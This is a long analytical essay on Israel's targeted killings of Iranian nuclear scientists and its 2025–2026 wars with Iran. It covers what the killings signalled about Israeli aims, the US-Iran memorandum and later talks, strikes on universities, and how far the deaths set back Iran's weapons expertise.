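Israel's legal argument implies a limit on its aims that its military statements do not. The law permits attacks on people for belonging to the armed forces or for what they are doing, but never simply for what they know. By arguing that the scientists were actively using their knowledge, Israel accepted in principle that a civilian who had stopped could not be attacked. This is a weak assurance, because Israel decides for itself who has stopped. The foreign ministry also maintains that Israel and Iran have been in a single armed conflict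 for years. If so, a ceasefire does not restore peacetime rules, and an SPND physicist remains a possible target even when there is no fighting. Zwanenburg doubts that a conflict existed before 13 June, because there had been no fighting for more than six months.

### What crossing a legal line can reveal

An act is good evidence of a state's aims only if a state with different aims would have been less likely to do it. Legal rules can help an observer infer those aims because they discourage some acts. If two governments both accept that civilian scientists are off limits, the one that kills them invites condemnation and gives its rival an excuse to do the same. A state that wants a few months' delay before negotiations may hold back for those reasons, while one determined to deny its rival a weapon for good is more likely to go ahead. Where no such rule exists, both kinds of state might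 attack, and the victim's government would learn less from the attack.

By not admitting the earlier killings, Israel avoided some of the consequences of breaking the rule and did not challenge the rule in public. It may have been willing to publish names in June 2025 because it no longer cared much about those consequences, or because it believed it had a legal case once the two countries were openly at war. What Iran should expect next depends heavily on which explanation is right.

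The disagreement among lawyers further weakens the inference. Everyone in the dispute accepts that civilians are protected, but they disagree about whether an SPND explosives expert loses that protection, so Iran can see a flagrant violation in an attack that Israel regards as permitted. Killing someone whom both sides regard as a civilian, such as one of the physics students Podvig worries about, would reveal much more about Israel's aims. Israel's ambassador insisted that nobody died for knowing physics, and its foreign ministry defended the killings as attacks on soldiers and weapons builders. If Israel killed students with no link to weapons work, it would break a rule it claims to follow, and Iran would have far better grounds for thinking that no change in its scientists' work could protect them.

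## The 2026 war and the talks that continued

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Over the next six weeks their strikes killed more of Iran's nuclear scientists and damaged many of the universities that train them. Even so, Iran exchanged peace proposals with Washington during the bombing and signed a memorandum in June. The memorandum soon failed, but in December Iran's foreign minister was still offering to talk.

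### From the February attack to the June memorandum

The war interrupted negotiations, as the Israeli attack of June 2025 had. Iran had offered in those talks to dilute its highly enriched uranium. The foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, called this "a big concession", according to Salem and Shalev's CNN article *Before winding down the war*. On the first day of the war the attackers killed Khamenei, the supreme leader, and other senior officials. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at American bases, and tightened its control of the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route for much of the Gulf's oil. On 8 March it named Khamenei's son Mojtaba as his successor.

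Diplomacy resumed before the bombing stopped. According to Xinhua's *Timeline* (2026), Israeli television reported on 24 March that the United States had sent Iran a 15-point peace plan through Pakistan. Iran rejected the plan on 6 April but sent back ten points of its own, and the two governments agreed a ceasefire two days later.

The mid-June memorandum went well beyond a truce. Naharnet's *Full text of US-Iran memorandum of understanding* (2026) reproduces the version an American official read to reporters. In it, the two countries declare a permanent end to the fighting and promise not to threaten or use force against each other. They also promise not to interfere in each other's internal affairs, which would rule out trying to replace the other's government. Iran reaffirms that it will not acquire or develop nuclear weapons, and agrees that its enriched uranium will at minimum be diluted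 on site under IAEA supervision. The United States agrees to end all sanctions on an agreed schedule and to work with regional partners on a reconstruction plan worth at least $300 billion. The two countries leave the future of Iranian enrichment to a final deal, due within 60 days.

On paper, Washington had named terms that Iran could meet, but they gave Iran's scientists much less reassurance. Israel did not sign, and the text refers only to the two countries' "allies in the current war". It bans military operations without mentioning covert ones, so an Iranian physicist could reasonably have wondered whether the ban covered a killing that Israel would never admit to.

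The memorandum broke down over shipping in the strait, a dispute that had nothing to do with scientists. The memorandum required Iran only to use its "best efforts" to keep commercial vessels safe, and the strait quickly became the main sticking point, according to ABC News' *How the US-Iran ceasefire and MOU broke down* (2026). American forces struck Iran after attacks on ships, Iran fired on American bases in the region, and on 8 July President Trump declared the ceasefire over. Ten days later an Iranian deputy foreign minister announced that Iran had stopped carrying out its obligations. The 60 days ran out on 17 August without a final deal.

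### The scientists killed in 2026

The opening strikes killed Jabal Amelian, the chairman of the military research body SPND. About a month later, another strike killed nine people, including Ali Fouladvand, SPND's head of research. Israel had already killed several of SPND's senior people in June 2025, so these two deaths added little to what Iran knew about Israeli aims.

The death of Mohammad Reza Kia is harder to interpret. In late March mourners carried his coffin through the mountain town of Asara, past banners that called the young nuclear scientist a martyr. Salem and Shalev found very little about him. He had written a few research papers and was a doctoral candidate in nuclear engineering at Amirkabir University of Technology from 2010 to 2017. His mother said he died in an attack. No public evidence shows that he worked on weapons or was the intended target, but someone doing secret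 work might well leave as little public evidence.

An Israeli security source gave Salem and Shalev a reason a man like Kia might be a target. "Every link in the nuclear production chain is a target," the source said, and the goal was "to cut off all the roots". The source's list included scientists, libraries, archives, chemical laboratories "and also the ranks that could replace them". It even included steel plants outside the military industry, because they might one day help Iran rebuild.

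This undermines the implied promise in Israel's June 2025 warnings that scientists who stayed away from weapons work would be safe. A young physicist who refuses a job at SPND could still fill a vacancy there later. If Israel targets possible replacements, he can comply with the warnings only by leaving physics or Iran.

The number of scientists killed in 2026 is unclear. Netanyahu announced the death of one senior nuclear scientist on 12 March and of two more later that month. On 9 July he told an air force graduation ceremony that Israel had killed 20 Iranian nuclear experts over the past year, according to 第一财经's *以总理称杀死伊朗20名核专家* (2026), a Chinese report that does not name them. He seems to have counted both wars, since he also mentioned two operations against Iran in that period. About nine died in 2026 if his 20 include the eleven scientists Israel named in 2025, and at most six if they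 include the "at least 14" that Israel's ambassador to France claimed.

On either reading, most of the roughly 100 scientists on Israel's original list probably survived both wars. Their survival is weak evidence of restraint, because many had gone into hiding.

### From weapons specialists to universities

Iran's science ministry reported that at least 30 universities had come under fire, while the British Society for Middle Eastern Studies reported damage to at least 16 universities and research centres. Hearst gives both figures in *How Iran's universities became a target of US-Israeli attacks*. They need not conflict, since a university can come under fire without suffering much damage.

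Casualty reports are far patchier and come from Iranian news agencies rather than independent investigators. Fars reported that a strike on Isfahan University of Technology in late March wounded four staff members. IRNA, the state agency, reported that an air strike on 22 March killed Saeed Shamghadri, an associate professor of electrical engineering, and his family. The IRNA report does not establish whether he was the target.

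Israel's military said it bombed Malek Ashtar University in Tehran because Iran's military industries used the site to develop components for nuclear weapons (Fabian, *IDF says it hit Tehran university site*). The university belongs to Iran's defence ministry, and Western governments had already sanctioned it over nuclear and missile work. Both a state that wanted only to stop a weapon and a state bent on permanent denial would have had good reason to bomb it, so the strike does little to show which aim Israel had.

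The strike on Sharif University of Technology, one of the region's leading engineering schools, could reveal more about the attackers' aims. On 6 April, the day Iran replied to the American peace plan, a blast damaged several of the university's buildings, including those of an artificial intelligence centre. The university's president said the centre's staff had spent two years training AI models in Persian. A student who worked there told Hearst that it had no military connection and that the aim seemed to be "to push Iran backwards scientifically". If he was right, a state that cared only about nuclear weapons had little reason to hit the centre. But a student may not know everything his university does for the armed forces, and the centre may not have been the target.

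Other strikes hit a plasma and laser laboratory at Shahid Beheshti University and destroyed laboratories at the Pasteur Institute that made vaccines. Mayssoun Sukarieh, a development scholar at King's College London, said in Times Higher Education's *Iran ceasefire brings hope after university attacks 'normalised'* (2026) that the American and Israeli governments had tried to justify such attacks by linking the universities to military research. She pointed out that the same reasoning would make every American and Israeli university a target. She contrasted the attacks with the 2003 Iraq war, which left about 80 percent of Iraq's institutions severely damaged, looted or destroyed. People regarded that destruction as collateral damage, she said, and nobody claimed to have done it on purpose.

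The wider the range of targets, the harder it is to name a concession that would protect them. Closing SPND, letting inspectors interview its staff and diluting Iran's uranium would each remove a reason for attacking weapons specialists. But Iran could not close its engineering faculties, and no arms control agreement would require it to. Attacks on a country's general ability to train engineers are therefore better evidence of permanent denial than the killing of SPND's chairman.

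This inference calls for caution. Iran had planned to disguise some weapons research as ordinary academic work, so even with limited aims, Israel might have concluded that it had to hit campuses to stop the research. The talk of cutting off roots comes from one anonymous official, who may have wanted to sound relentless. Salem and Shalev also describe an effort to cripple Iran's expertise before the war wound down. Like the second strike on Sedighi Saber in 2025, this suggests that Israel expected to have to stop. The university strikes that Hearst describes all came before the April ceasefire.

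Asma Abdi, a researcher at the University of Exeter, told Hearst that universities had been the main battleground of the anti-government protests in February. An attacker that hoped Iranians would overthrow their rulers therefore had a reason to leave the campuses standing. Bombing them makes more sense as an attack on Iran's technology than as part of an attempt to change its government.

### "The hand is still outstretched"

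Netanyahu talked about killing scientists and reaching an agreement in the same statement. In the version DefenseMirror published on 24 March in *Israel Killed Two Iranian Nuclear Scientists in Past Days* (2026), he announced that Israel had killed two more nuclear scientists, "and the hand is still outstretched".

This was probably a threat, although in English it sounds like an offer of peace. In the Book of Isaiah, God's hand is "stretched out still" because he has more punishment to deliver, and modern Hebrew speakers use the phrase to mean that there is more to come. The rest of the statement is better evidence that Netanyahu thought killing was compatible with bargaining. He said he had spoken to Trump about a possible agreement that would secure the aims of the war. On this view, a deal could preserve the gains made by killing scientists and wrecking laboratories.

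The events of the next two weeks are consistent with that view. Fouladvand died and the universities came under attack while Washington and Tehran exchanged proposals through Pakistan, and the ceasefire followed. Nobody can tell whether or how the killings affected Iran's willingness to stop, because Iran was also under heavy bombardment and had leverage over the world's oil supply.

Netanyahu said in his July speech that Iran would not have nuclear weapons "with or without a deal", as The Jerusalem Post reported in *Benjamin Netanyahu says Iran will never have nuclear weapons*. Iran could accept this demand, since it says it does not want such weapons. But Israel kept the right to decide for itself whether Iran was complying, so a deal with Washington would not necessarily stop Israeli attacks.

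Araghchi's main demand in November was a stronger promise that the attacks would end. He told a state-owned newspaper that Iran wanted an agreement ensuring "there was no further war" and guarantees that Washington was serious, according to Reuters' *Araqchi says Iran wants diplomacy to end war; Trump says terms unacceptable* (2026). He also insisted on keeping enriched uranium in the country but thought "a fair solution" was possible. Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, had said earlier that month that the uranium would not leave Iran, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*.

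Days of talks between Iran and Qatari mediators ended around the start of November with altered proposals but no breakthrough, according to Reuters' *Iran says contacts over ending war continue after talks finish* (2026). The United States and Iran kept exchanging proposals despite new American strikes, Euronews' *Qatar sees 'hope' for US-Iran deal as proposals exchanged in real time* (2026) reported. Iran then sent Washington a nuclear proposal through Qatar. The proposal was conditional on the United States first meeting seven Iranian demands, a senior official said in Reuters' *Iran sent nuclear proposal to the US via Qatar* (2026).

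Trump said on 20 November that Iran wanted a deal, but not one he found acceptable. On 1 December he said he was no longer looking for an agreement "in any way, shape, or form" (Reuters, *Trump says US is not looking for an agreement with Iran*, 2026). On 5 December Araghchi called the June memorandum an "available basis" for negotiations (Xinhua, *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness*, 2026). In remarks published the next day, he said Iran did not trust the United States but that "the path of diplomacy is not closed" (Xinhua, *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks*, 2026).

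So in early December the American government was publicly rejecting an agreement, while Iran, whose scientists had been killed, was asking for talks on its own terms. If the killings had convinced Tehran that bargaining was pointless, one would expect the reverse. But professing willingness to talk is easy, and Iran might have done so to keep Qatar and Pakistan on its side even if it expected nothing from Washington.

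A change of government in Israel may not give Iran much more assurance. Trump said he had spoken to Gadi Eisenkot, whom Israel's president had asked to form the next government, and that they agreed Iran should never be allowed to have a nuclear weapon. China's state broadcaster, 央视新闻, reported the remark in *特朗普：美国已无意与伊朗达成协议以结束冲突* (2026).

### The larger signal of killing Iran's leaders

Iran had much stronger evidence about its enemies' aims than the fate of its scientists. The attackers killed its head of state on the first day of the 2026 war. Israel's defence minister, Israel Katz, boasted at the July ceremony that Israel had killed Khamenei and severely wounded his son and successor. During the war of June 2025, Netanyahu had already called on Iranians to rise up. A government has little to gain from giving up uranium in a bargain with someone who wants to overthrow it.

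This makes it almost impossible to isolate what the scientists' deaths signalled in 2026. Amelian died in the same opening wave of strikes as Khamenei. Israel's military chief, Eyal Zamir, grouped the two kinds of target when he described a surprise attack that eliminated "the leaders of the ayatollah regime, the nuclear officials, the weapons industry", according to Israel National News. Iran's leaders could have concluded that spring that Israel's aims were unlimited without considering the scientists' deaths.

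Killing a supreme leader is a far clearer sign of unlimited aims than killing a researcher, yet Iran signed a memorandum with one of the attackers less than four months after its own was killed. Killing scientists alone is therefore very unlikely to rule out an agreement, though it may have made Iran ask for more or trust less.

Iran may also have signed without changing its view of what its enemies had wanted in February. Aims can shrink during a war, especially when the war goes badly or becomes expensive. The commander of the Revolutionary Guards' navy said in December that traffic through the Strait of Hormuz had fallen from more than 3,600 vessels a month to five or six a day. He had reason to exaggerate, but a closure on anything like that scale gave Washington a reason to settle, whatever its original aims. Trump's position in December was ambiguous. He said he was not seeking a change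 of leadership in Iran, but that it would be fine if it happened.

### Iranian threats and an alleged plot

In March Iran declared American university campuses in the Middle East "legitimate targets", after claiming that American and Israeli strikes had hit several of its own universities. The Revolutionary Guards also threatened technology companies. The threat to the campuses is fairly direct evidence of imitation, since Iran tied it to the attacks on its own universities.

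On 16 September 2026 the Jerusalem District Court convicted four men in connection with an alleged Iranian plot against an Israeli nuclear scientist and his family. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Iranian assassination plot on Israeli nuclear scientist ends in convictions*, two pleaded guilty to failing to prevent a terrorist act, and two to helping another defendant stay in touch with a foreign agent. The court convicted none of them of planning to kill the scientist. Three other defendants, including the man who allegedly received the assignment, were still on trial.

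The indictment alleges that someone acting for Iran contacted that man in September 2024, offered to pay him for various tasks, and later told him to form a cell to carry out the killing. Members of the group drove to the Weizmann Institute of Science, south of Tel Aviv. Security staff refused to let them in, so two of the group filmed the entrance. The men also carried out much cruder tasks. They sprayed graffiti in Jerusalem and photographed it, and one arranged for someone to throw a stun grenade at an empty house and filmed it to look like an attack on a Jewish home.

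If the allegations are true, Iran was prepared to do to Israel what Israel had done to it. The killings of June 2025 cannot have prompted the operation, because the first contact came nine months earlier, but they may have affected what came later. Iran could have been copying the killings of 2010 to 2012 or the killing of Fakhrizadeh, or just looking for a prominent Israeli to attack.

The plot is also a test of the argument about signals, with the roles reversed. Israel is widely believed to have had nuclear weapons for decades, and nobody would conclude from an order to kill one of its scientists that Iran expected to take those weapons away. Iran more likely wanted revenge, or wanted Israelis to feel as exposed as Iranians did. A state can kill a rival's scientist without planning to deny the rival a technology, which is another reason such a killing alone is poor evidence that the state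 aims at permanent denial.

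## How far the killings set back Iran's weapons knowledge

A weapons programme can recover from the killing of a scientist if other people can do his work. Iran probably lost more weapons experience in the June 2025 attacks than in all the earlier killings combined. The public evidence does not show how long Iran would need to replace that experience, because outsiders know a fair amount about the scientists who were killed but very little about those who are still alive.

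### Skills that documents do not record

The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, distinguish explicit knowledge, which people can put into words, diagrams or computer files, from tacit knowledge, which is skill they cannot fully write down, such as how to ride a bicycle. People usually learn a tacit skill by practising alongside someone who already has it. Such skills fade without practice and can die out if nobody passes them on. Anyone can copy a document, but a country that has lost a tacit skill has to develop it again, which may be as hard as it was the first time.

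The book version of the study, in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, draws on interviews with nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. American designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, but they said they still needed judgement to know which results to trust. One had tried to write a classified textbook of weapon design and failed because the subject was "too dynamic". The United States had only about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, and a new one who already knew the relevant physics took about five years to become useful.

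The history of other bomb programmes also suggests that designs and equipment are not enough without skilled people. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of an American implosion bomb, yet Soviet scientists took four years to build their copy, slightly longer than the Americans had spent on the original. Much of that time went into producing plutonium, so skill was not the only constraint. Pakistan reportedly received a proven Chinese design and still needed several years to master it. Iraq bought much of the equipment it wanted before 1991, but a shortage of skilled people held it back.

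These findings have limits. Many of the designers opposed a ban on nuclear tests, and they had an interest in stressing judgement because it was an argument against a ban. They also worked on compact, advanced warheads, and a larger, simpler bomb leaves more room for error. MacKenzie and Spinardi decline to say how many months or years a design takes. In a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they accept that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device fairly quickly.

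Iran may have been considering a short cut of this kind. *Killing the 'brain trust'* (Mekhennet, Strobel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the CIA gathered intelligence from 2023 onwards that researchers at SPND were exploring a crude bomb. The agency thought Iran could produce one in about six months if Khamenei reversed his religious ban on nuclear weapons. Iran could not have tested this bomb or delivered it by ballistic missile. Iran would need less of the judgement that the American designers described if it settled for a cruder weapon.

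The study also weakens the claim that a state cannot surrender knowledge, which is the second step in the argument that killing scientists signals unlimited aims. A state that stops weapons work and trains no successors slowly gives up its tacit knowledge. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggest that a gap of about two generations might be enough. In the meantime, scientists can do other work. Agahi (2026), in *You can destroy a facility. What about knowledge?*, points to the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1992 partly to offer former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful jobs. The jobs gave them less reason to sell what they knew, though they still knew how to build a bomb. A government could offer to give up knowledge in this way as a concession, though an attacker in a hurry may think it far too slow.

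### What the eleven men knew

The Institute for Science and International Security makes the best case that the damage will last. It describes the eleven men on Israel's list, mostly Amad Plan veterans with an average age of 60, as some of the programme's most capable and experienced people. Six were experts in explosives or in detonating them at many points at once, which an implosion bomb requires. Four were experts in neutron initiators, the devices that start the chain reaction at the right moment. At least three knew the computer codes used to simulate a weapon, and four knew how to measure what happens when its components are tested.

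Many of the men belonged to several of these groups. The Institute's counts of men in eight fields, including missiles and foreign purchasing, add up to at least 26, an average of more than two fields per man. One death could therefore weaken several parts of the programme. Several of the men had also been senior managers, so a death could remove someone who understood how the parts fitted together.

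The losses look most concentrated among scientists who could calculate a bomb's yield, the energy it would release. Abdolhamid Minouchehr, Ahmadreza Zolfaghari and Amir Hossein Feghhi all taught nuclear engineering at Shahid Beheshti University. The Institute quotes the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that relied partly on unnamed government sources, as saying that each had rare expertise in this work. All three had published with Majid Shahriari, whom attackers killed in 2010. They were still alive to carry on after his death, but by the end of June 2025 they were dead too. However, yield calculation may be easier to relearn than work with explosives, because much of the physics is the same as in civilian reactors.

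Israel also tried to destroy the written record. It hit a copy of the nuclear archive in the basement of the project's headquarters, along with weapons development sites that probably held more data. The documents would have helped replacements learn, so losing them as well as the scientists hurts Iran more than losing either alone. But Iran still had this copy seven years after Israel stole the archive from a Tehran warehouse, and it may well have others.

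The Institute disputes the claim that knowledge cannot be destroyed, arguing that it can be "forgotten, lost, or suppressed". It thinks that in such a secretive programme, full knowledge of the latest work probably existed only in a few people's heads. This is plausible, but the Institute infers it from how secret programmes tend to work and does not show that these eleven scientists were the people who held that knowledge.

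The scientists' age makes the loss harder to judge. Most of them would have retired within ten or fifteen years, so the killings mainly cut short the time they had to train successors. How much Iran lost depends on how much training they had already done. Their Amad experience was more than twenty years old, and skills fade without practice. But if nobody in Iran had repeated the Amad experiments since 2003, these men may have been among the last who had done them.

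### What colleagues and students may still know

Jordan and Whitlark conclude from their cases that killing scientists may delay a weapons programme but is unlikely to end one, and could make a country want nuclear weapons more. They also note that thousands more scientists may be working inside Iran.

Both points need qualification. In most of their cases the attacker covertly targeted one or two people, and they describe June 2025 as atypical because Israel killed many experts at once while bombing the facilities, so the record of small attacks is a weak guide to what a large one can do. Most of the thousands of people in a nuclear programme run reactors, enrich uranium or do research unrelated to bombs. The American laboratories employed thousands of people but had about fifty good designers. The number that matters for Iran is probably closer to the roughly 100 scientists on Israel's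 original list, most of whom survived June 2025.

The best reason to expect a recovery is that nearly all the men killed also worked at universities. Tehranchi supervised dozens of theses, and the Institute describes Fereydoon Abbasi as committed to building a pool of graduates for the secret programme to recruit from. A journalist on the Frontline investigation reported that Israel targeted older scientists, while Iran had spent a decade or more pushing younger people into theoretical physics and nuclear work.

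A degree in nuclear engineering does not teach anyone to build a bomb, but MacKenzie and Spinardi found that people can also learn relevant skills outside nuclear weapons programmes. Reactor designers learn how neutrons behave in uranium, and engineers who develop anti-tank weapons learn to shape explosions. A graduate with that background would start well ahead of a beginner but some years behind his teacher.

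Iran's weapons scientists had foreseen the problem. In the 2003 meetings where they wound down the Amad Plan, Tehranchi called for a policy of documenting all their work. His colleague Masoud Ali-Mohammadi, who was killed in the 2010 campaign, said they should gather the records and not lose good staff. Nobody outside Iran knows how well their successors followed this advice.

Iranian officials have given different accounts of the damage. Mohammad Eslami, the head of the atomic energy organisation, told Frontline that the killings had "zero impact". The president of Shahid Beheshti University, which lost five professors, said their deaths had left a gap that would take time to fill, although others could replace them. The president's account is more believable because he had reason to play down the loss but still acknowledged it.

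### Official estimates of the delay

The only official estimate that attributes a delay to the deaths alone came from Joshua Zarka, Israel's ambassador to France. During the war, he said in an interview carried by Arab News that the disappearance of "the whole group" had thrown the programme back "by quite a number of years". He gave no figure and did not explain how he knew. He was also defending the operation, and the whole group had not disappeared, since most of the scientists on the original list were alive. The Israeli commander who spoke to Frontline called the killings a major setback but did not estimate how long a delay they caused.

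Other officials, from the United States, Israel and the IAEA, told Mekhennet and colleagues that the attacks as a whole had probably set Iran's nuclear work back years. Early assessments in June 2025 had suggested that the bombing might have cost Iran only months. The later estimate does not separate the delay caused by the scientists' deaths from the delay caused by wrecked centrifuges. The damage to the facilities is also uncertain, because Iran has kept inspectors away from the main sites. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said that any evaluation without physical access is partial.

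Assessments from 2026 are no more precise. At a conference in July, Avner Vilan, a former senior Israeli security official, said that Iran still had about 450 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, some working centrifuges and the expertise to continue. ynet's *There's no single component* (2026) reports that Sima Shine, a former head of research at the Mossad, said at the same conference that Iran could reach nuclear weapons capability within weeks if it kept its uranium and went on running advanced centrifuges. She probably meant material for a bomb rather than a finished weapon. In November the Israeli analyst Ephraim Asculai said that the strikes had delayed the programme significantly but that Iran had the resources to rebuild, according to Cohen's *The threat from Isfahan* (2026). None of the three said how far the deaths had set Iran back.

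Even perfect information might not yield a single figure for the delay caused by killing the scientists, because delays that run at the same time do not add up. Suppose Iran needed three years to restore its enrichment and two years to train a new design team. If it did both at once, it would need three years in total, and the killings would have added nothing. But if Iran could dig out its buried uranium and finish enriching it at a hidden site within six months, it would still have to wait for the design team, and the killings would have added eighteen months. The delay caused by the killings therefore depends on how badly the bombing damaged the rest of the programme.

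Iran expanded its enrichment after Fakhrizadeh was killed, and Agahi cites this as evidence that killings do not work. The expansion shows that Iran could still enrich uranium without him, which few people doubted, but not whether his death slowed work on the weapon itself.

### Why the number of dead gives no delay

A simple calculation shows how little the number of deaths reveals. Imagine a bomb programme with six specialisms and five experts in each, 30 people in all, and an attacker who kills 11 of them at random. The explosives group, for example, disappears only if all five of its members are among the dead. The other six victims can then be any of the remaining 25 experts, so the chance of this is

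C(25,6) / C(30,11) = 177,100 / 54,627,300 ≈ 0.3 percent,

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. The chance that at least one of the six groups disappears is about 2 percent. A programme like this would lose over a third of its experts and almost certainly keep every specialism.

Suppose that only two of the five experts in each group have done the work themselves, and the other three know it from documents. If 11 of the 30 again die at random, the chance that at least one group loses both of its experienced members is about 59 percent. An attacker who can choose the victims can eliminate any one group with five killings, or any two with ten.

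Israel did choose its victims, so the first calculation understates the damage its planners could do. But they seem to have picked the most valuable individuals rather than trying to kill everyone in one field, and the deaths on the Institute's list are spread across several fields. To estimate the damage, an analyst would have to know how many people in each field survived and which of them had practical experience. Iran has good reason to keep this secret, and Israel has not published what it knows.

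Real programmes are also more complicated than the example. A group with one survivor can continue, but slowly, and the survivor may have to stop his own work to teach. Engineers can sometimes change a design to avoid needing a skill they have lost. Israel also kept attacking, and the deaths of SPND's chairman and its head of research in 2026 may have removed some of the people who were rebuilding after 2025.

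### Recruits, secrecy and the wish for a bomb

Killings can also slow a programme by frightening people who might have joined it. Recruits had reason to fear for their lives after Israel's warnings of June 2025, and to fear their own colleagues because of its rewards for informants. The Institute expects this fear to make recovery harder. According to the Las Vegas Sun, some American officials argued similarly after Fakhrizadeh's death in 2020 that other scientists could hardly feel safe if Iran could not protect a man with so many guards.

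SPND still had researchers after that message, and according to the CIA they were exploring a faster route to a bomb three years later. The threats of 2025 were broader and followed far more deaths, so they may deter more people, but no public evidence shows how many Iranians have refused weapons work since then. A programme may also need only a few dozen willing people, and those who volunteer despite the danger are likely to be unusually committed.

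The danger also gives Iran a reason to tell fewer people about the work, since anyone who knows about it could inform on it. But tacit knowledge passes between people who work together, so secrecy makes it harder to train successors. Secrecy also leaves each specialism with fewer experts, as in the second version of the calculation, and so makes Iran more vulnerable to further killings. Iran reportedly hid most of the surviving scientists after the 2025 war, which may have saved their lives but also separated those who taught from their students.

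Jordan and Whitlark warn that killing scientists can make a country want the bomb more. American intelligence judged that Iran was not yet building a bomb, so delaying one gains Israel little if the attacks persuade Iran's leaders to build it. Shine said in July 2026 that the dominant voices in Iran now called nuclear weapons a necessity, though she added that Iran might still decide against them. Western officials also considered covert weapons work more likely than before the first strikes, according to The Yeshiva World's *Western Analysts*. But the scientists' deaths are only one possible reason for this change. Iran had also suffered two bombing campaigns, and the second had killed Khamenei, whose religious ban had been an obstacle to a bomb since 2003.

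## What Iran's leaders concluded about Israeli aims

In 2012, 2020, 2025 and 2026, Iranian leaders said that their enemies wanted to stop the country's scientific progress and were using the bomb as a pretext. If they believed this, they thought Israel's aims were unlimited, because Iran would still train physicists even if it gave up every centrifuge. But Khamenei had linked the nuclear programme to a wider struggle before the killings of 2010 to 2012, and his government negotiated while its officials repeated the accusation. Iran's debate in late 2026 about leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which it promises not to acquire nuclear weapons, is better evidence of what its leaders believe than these statements are.

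### The enemy of Iranian science

Khamenei gave a full version of the argument to nuclear scientists on 22 February 2012, six weeks after a bomb killed Ahmadi Roshan. The Iran Primer's *Part I* quotes him as saying that a few countries dominated the world through "scientific monopoly" and feared that other nations would break it. He said their governments knew that Iran was not seeking nuclear weapons, because it considered possessing them "a big sin". He pointed out that sanctions went back to the start of the revolution, while the nuclear issue was recent. He concluded that his enemies' main problem was Iran's determination to be independent.

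The dates show only that Iran and the United States had other disputes before the nuclear one. A government with several grievances can still lift the sanctions tied to one of them, as the United States did under the 2015 nuclear deal.

Officials who wanted better relations with the West also made this argument. After Fakhrizadeh's death in 2020, President Rouhani blamed enemies who had failed to stop Iran's scientific progress. Iran's ambassador to the United Nations called the killing an attempt "to disrupt Iran's scientific and technological development", according to The Iran Primer.

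Khamenei repeated the argument in July 2025, at a memorial for the commanders and scientists killed the month before. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Khamenei Says West Is Using Nuclear Program as Excuse to Confront Iran* (2025) quotes him as calling the nuclear issue, enrichment and human rights "nothing but excuses". "What they are after is your religion and knowledge," he said. He added that they were upset by Iran's ability to produce new ideas, including in the humanities and religious studies (Sputnik's *US Uses Iranian Nuclear Program as Excuse for Confrontation* (2025)), though nobody has suggested that Israel bombed Iran because of its work in those two fields.

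The charge became easier to believe in 2026, when bombs hit universities. In late March the foreign ministry spokesman, Esmail Baghaei, accused the attackers of trying to paralyse the country's scientific base and called their concern about the nuclear programme "a vicious pretext" (Lee, 2026, *Iranian universities under bombardment*). In April the science minister, Hossein Simaei, spoke of "scientific crimes" outside the ruins of the Aerospace Research Institute and said its researchers had worked on civilian subjects such as biology, agriculture and surveying. *Iran Confirms at Least 60 University Students and 10 Professors Killed* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports his remarks and Israel's reply that such institutions have close links to the military. Aerospace research can also be used for missiles, so the minister's description may have been incomplete.

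Some outsiders agree with the Iranian reading. Eskandar Sadeghi-Boroujerdi, who teaches international relations at the University of St Andrews, wrote that killing scientists and bombing universities served the single strategic objective of erasing the expertise behind Iran's technological development. He inferred this from the range of targets.

Iran's leaders responded to this reading by carrying on, since slowing down would gain nothing if the enemy objected to Iranian science as such. In 2012 Iran's atomic energy organisation declared "Our path is irreversible", according to TheBlaze's *Iranian newspaper calls for retaliation against Israel over assassination of nuclear scientist* (2012). Forty days after the June 2025 attacks, Khamenei promised that military and scientific work would speed up (Shafaq News' *Iran's Khamenei urges more military, scientific progress* (2025)).

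### Larijani's reply

Ali Larijani, then secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, gave the best-known Iranian answer to the idea that knowledge can be destroyed. When Frontline's correspondent asked him in 2025 how far the strikes had set back the nuclear programme, he replied that no attack could destroy it. Once a country has discovered a technology, he said, its enemies "can't take the discovery away". He compared Iran to an inventor whose machine has been stolen but who still knows how to make another.

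The comparison works well for centrifuges, which Iran has built by the thousand, but less well for a nuclear weapon, which Iran says it has never tried to build. Building a weapon takes practical skills, and Israel had just killed many of the people best placed to teach them.

Larijani's claim also has two opposite implications for bargaining. If nobody can take the knowledge away, Iran cannot give it up either, and an Israeli government that fears the knowledge itself will never feel safe. But an attacker who accepts that the knowledge is permanent has a reason to settle for verified limits on its use. Larijani, whom Israel killed in March 2026, probably preferred the second implication, since he told the same interviewer that nuclear weapons were not Iran's policy.

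Foreign Minister Araghchi gave a different reason for keeping enrichment. He told Fox News that Iran could not give it up because it was "an achievement of our own scientists" (The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's Khamenei accuses West of using nuclear demands as an excuse*). He also said that "blood, sweat, and tears" had gone into the programme, according to FDD's *‘They Are After Your Religion and Your Knowledge’* (2025), a brief from a hawkish Washington think tank. Even if Iran's leaders learn nothing about Israeli aims from the scientists' deaths, those deaths can make a concession harder, because a minister who trades away enrichment after such a war has to explain to the families what the scientists died for.

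### Was Fakhrizadeh's killing a trap?

Many officials thought Fakhrizadeh's killers wanted to provoke Iran. On the day he died in November 2020, Khamenei's military adviser, Hossein Dehghan, said the killing was an attempt to push Iran into war before President Trump left office (bne IntelliNews' *Israel out to provoke war in dying days of Trump* (2020)). Rouhani said Iran's enemies were anxious in those weeks because they felt their pressure on Iran easing. In mid-December he said Israel's main goal was war in Trump's last days.

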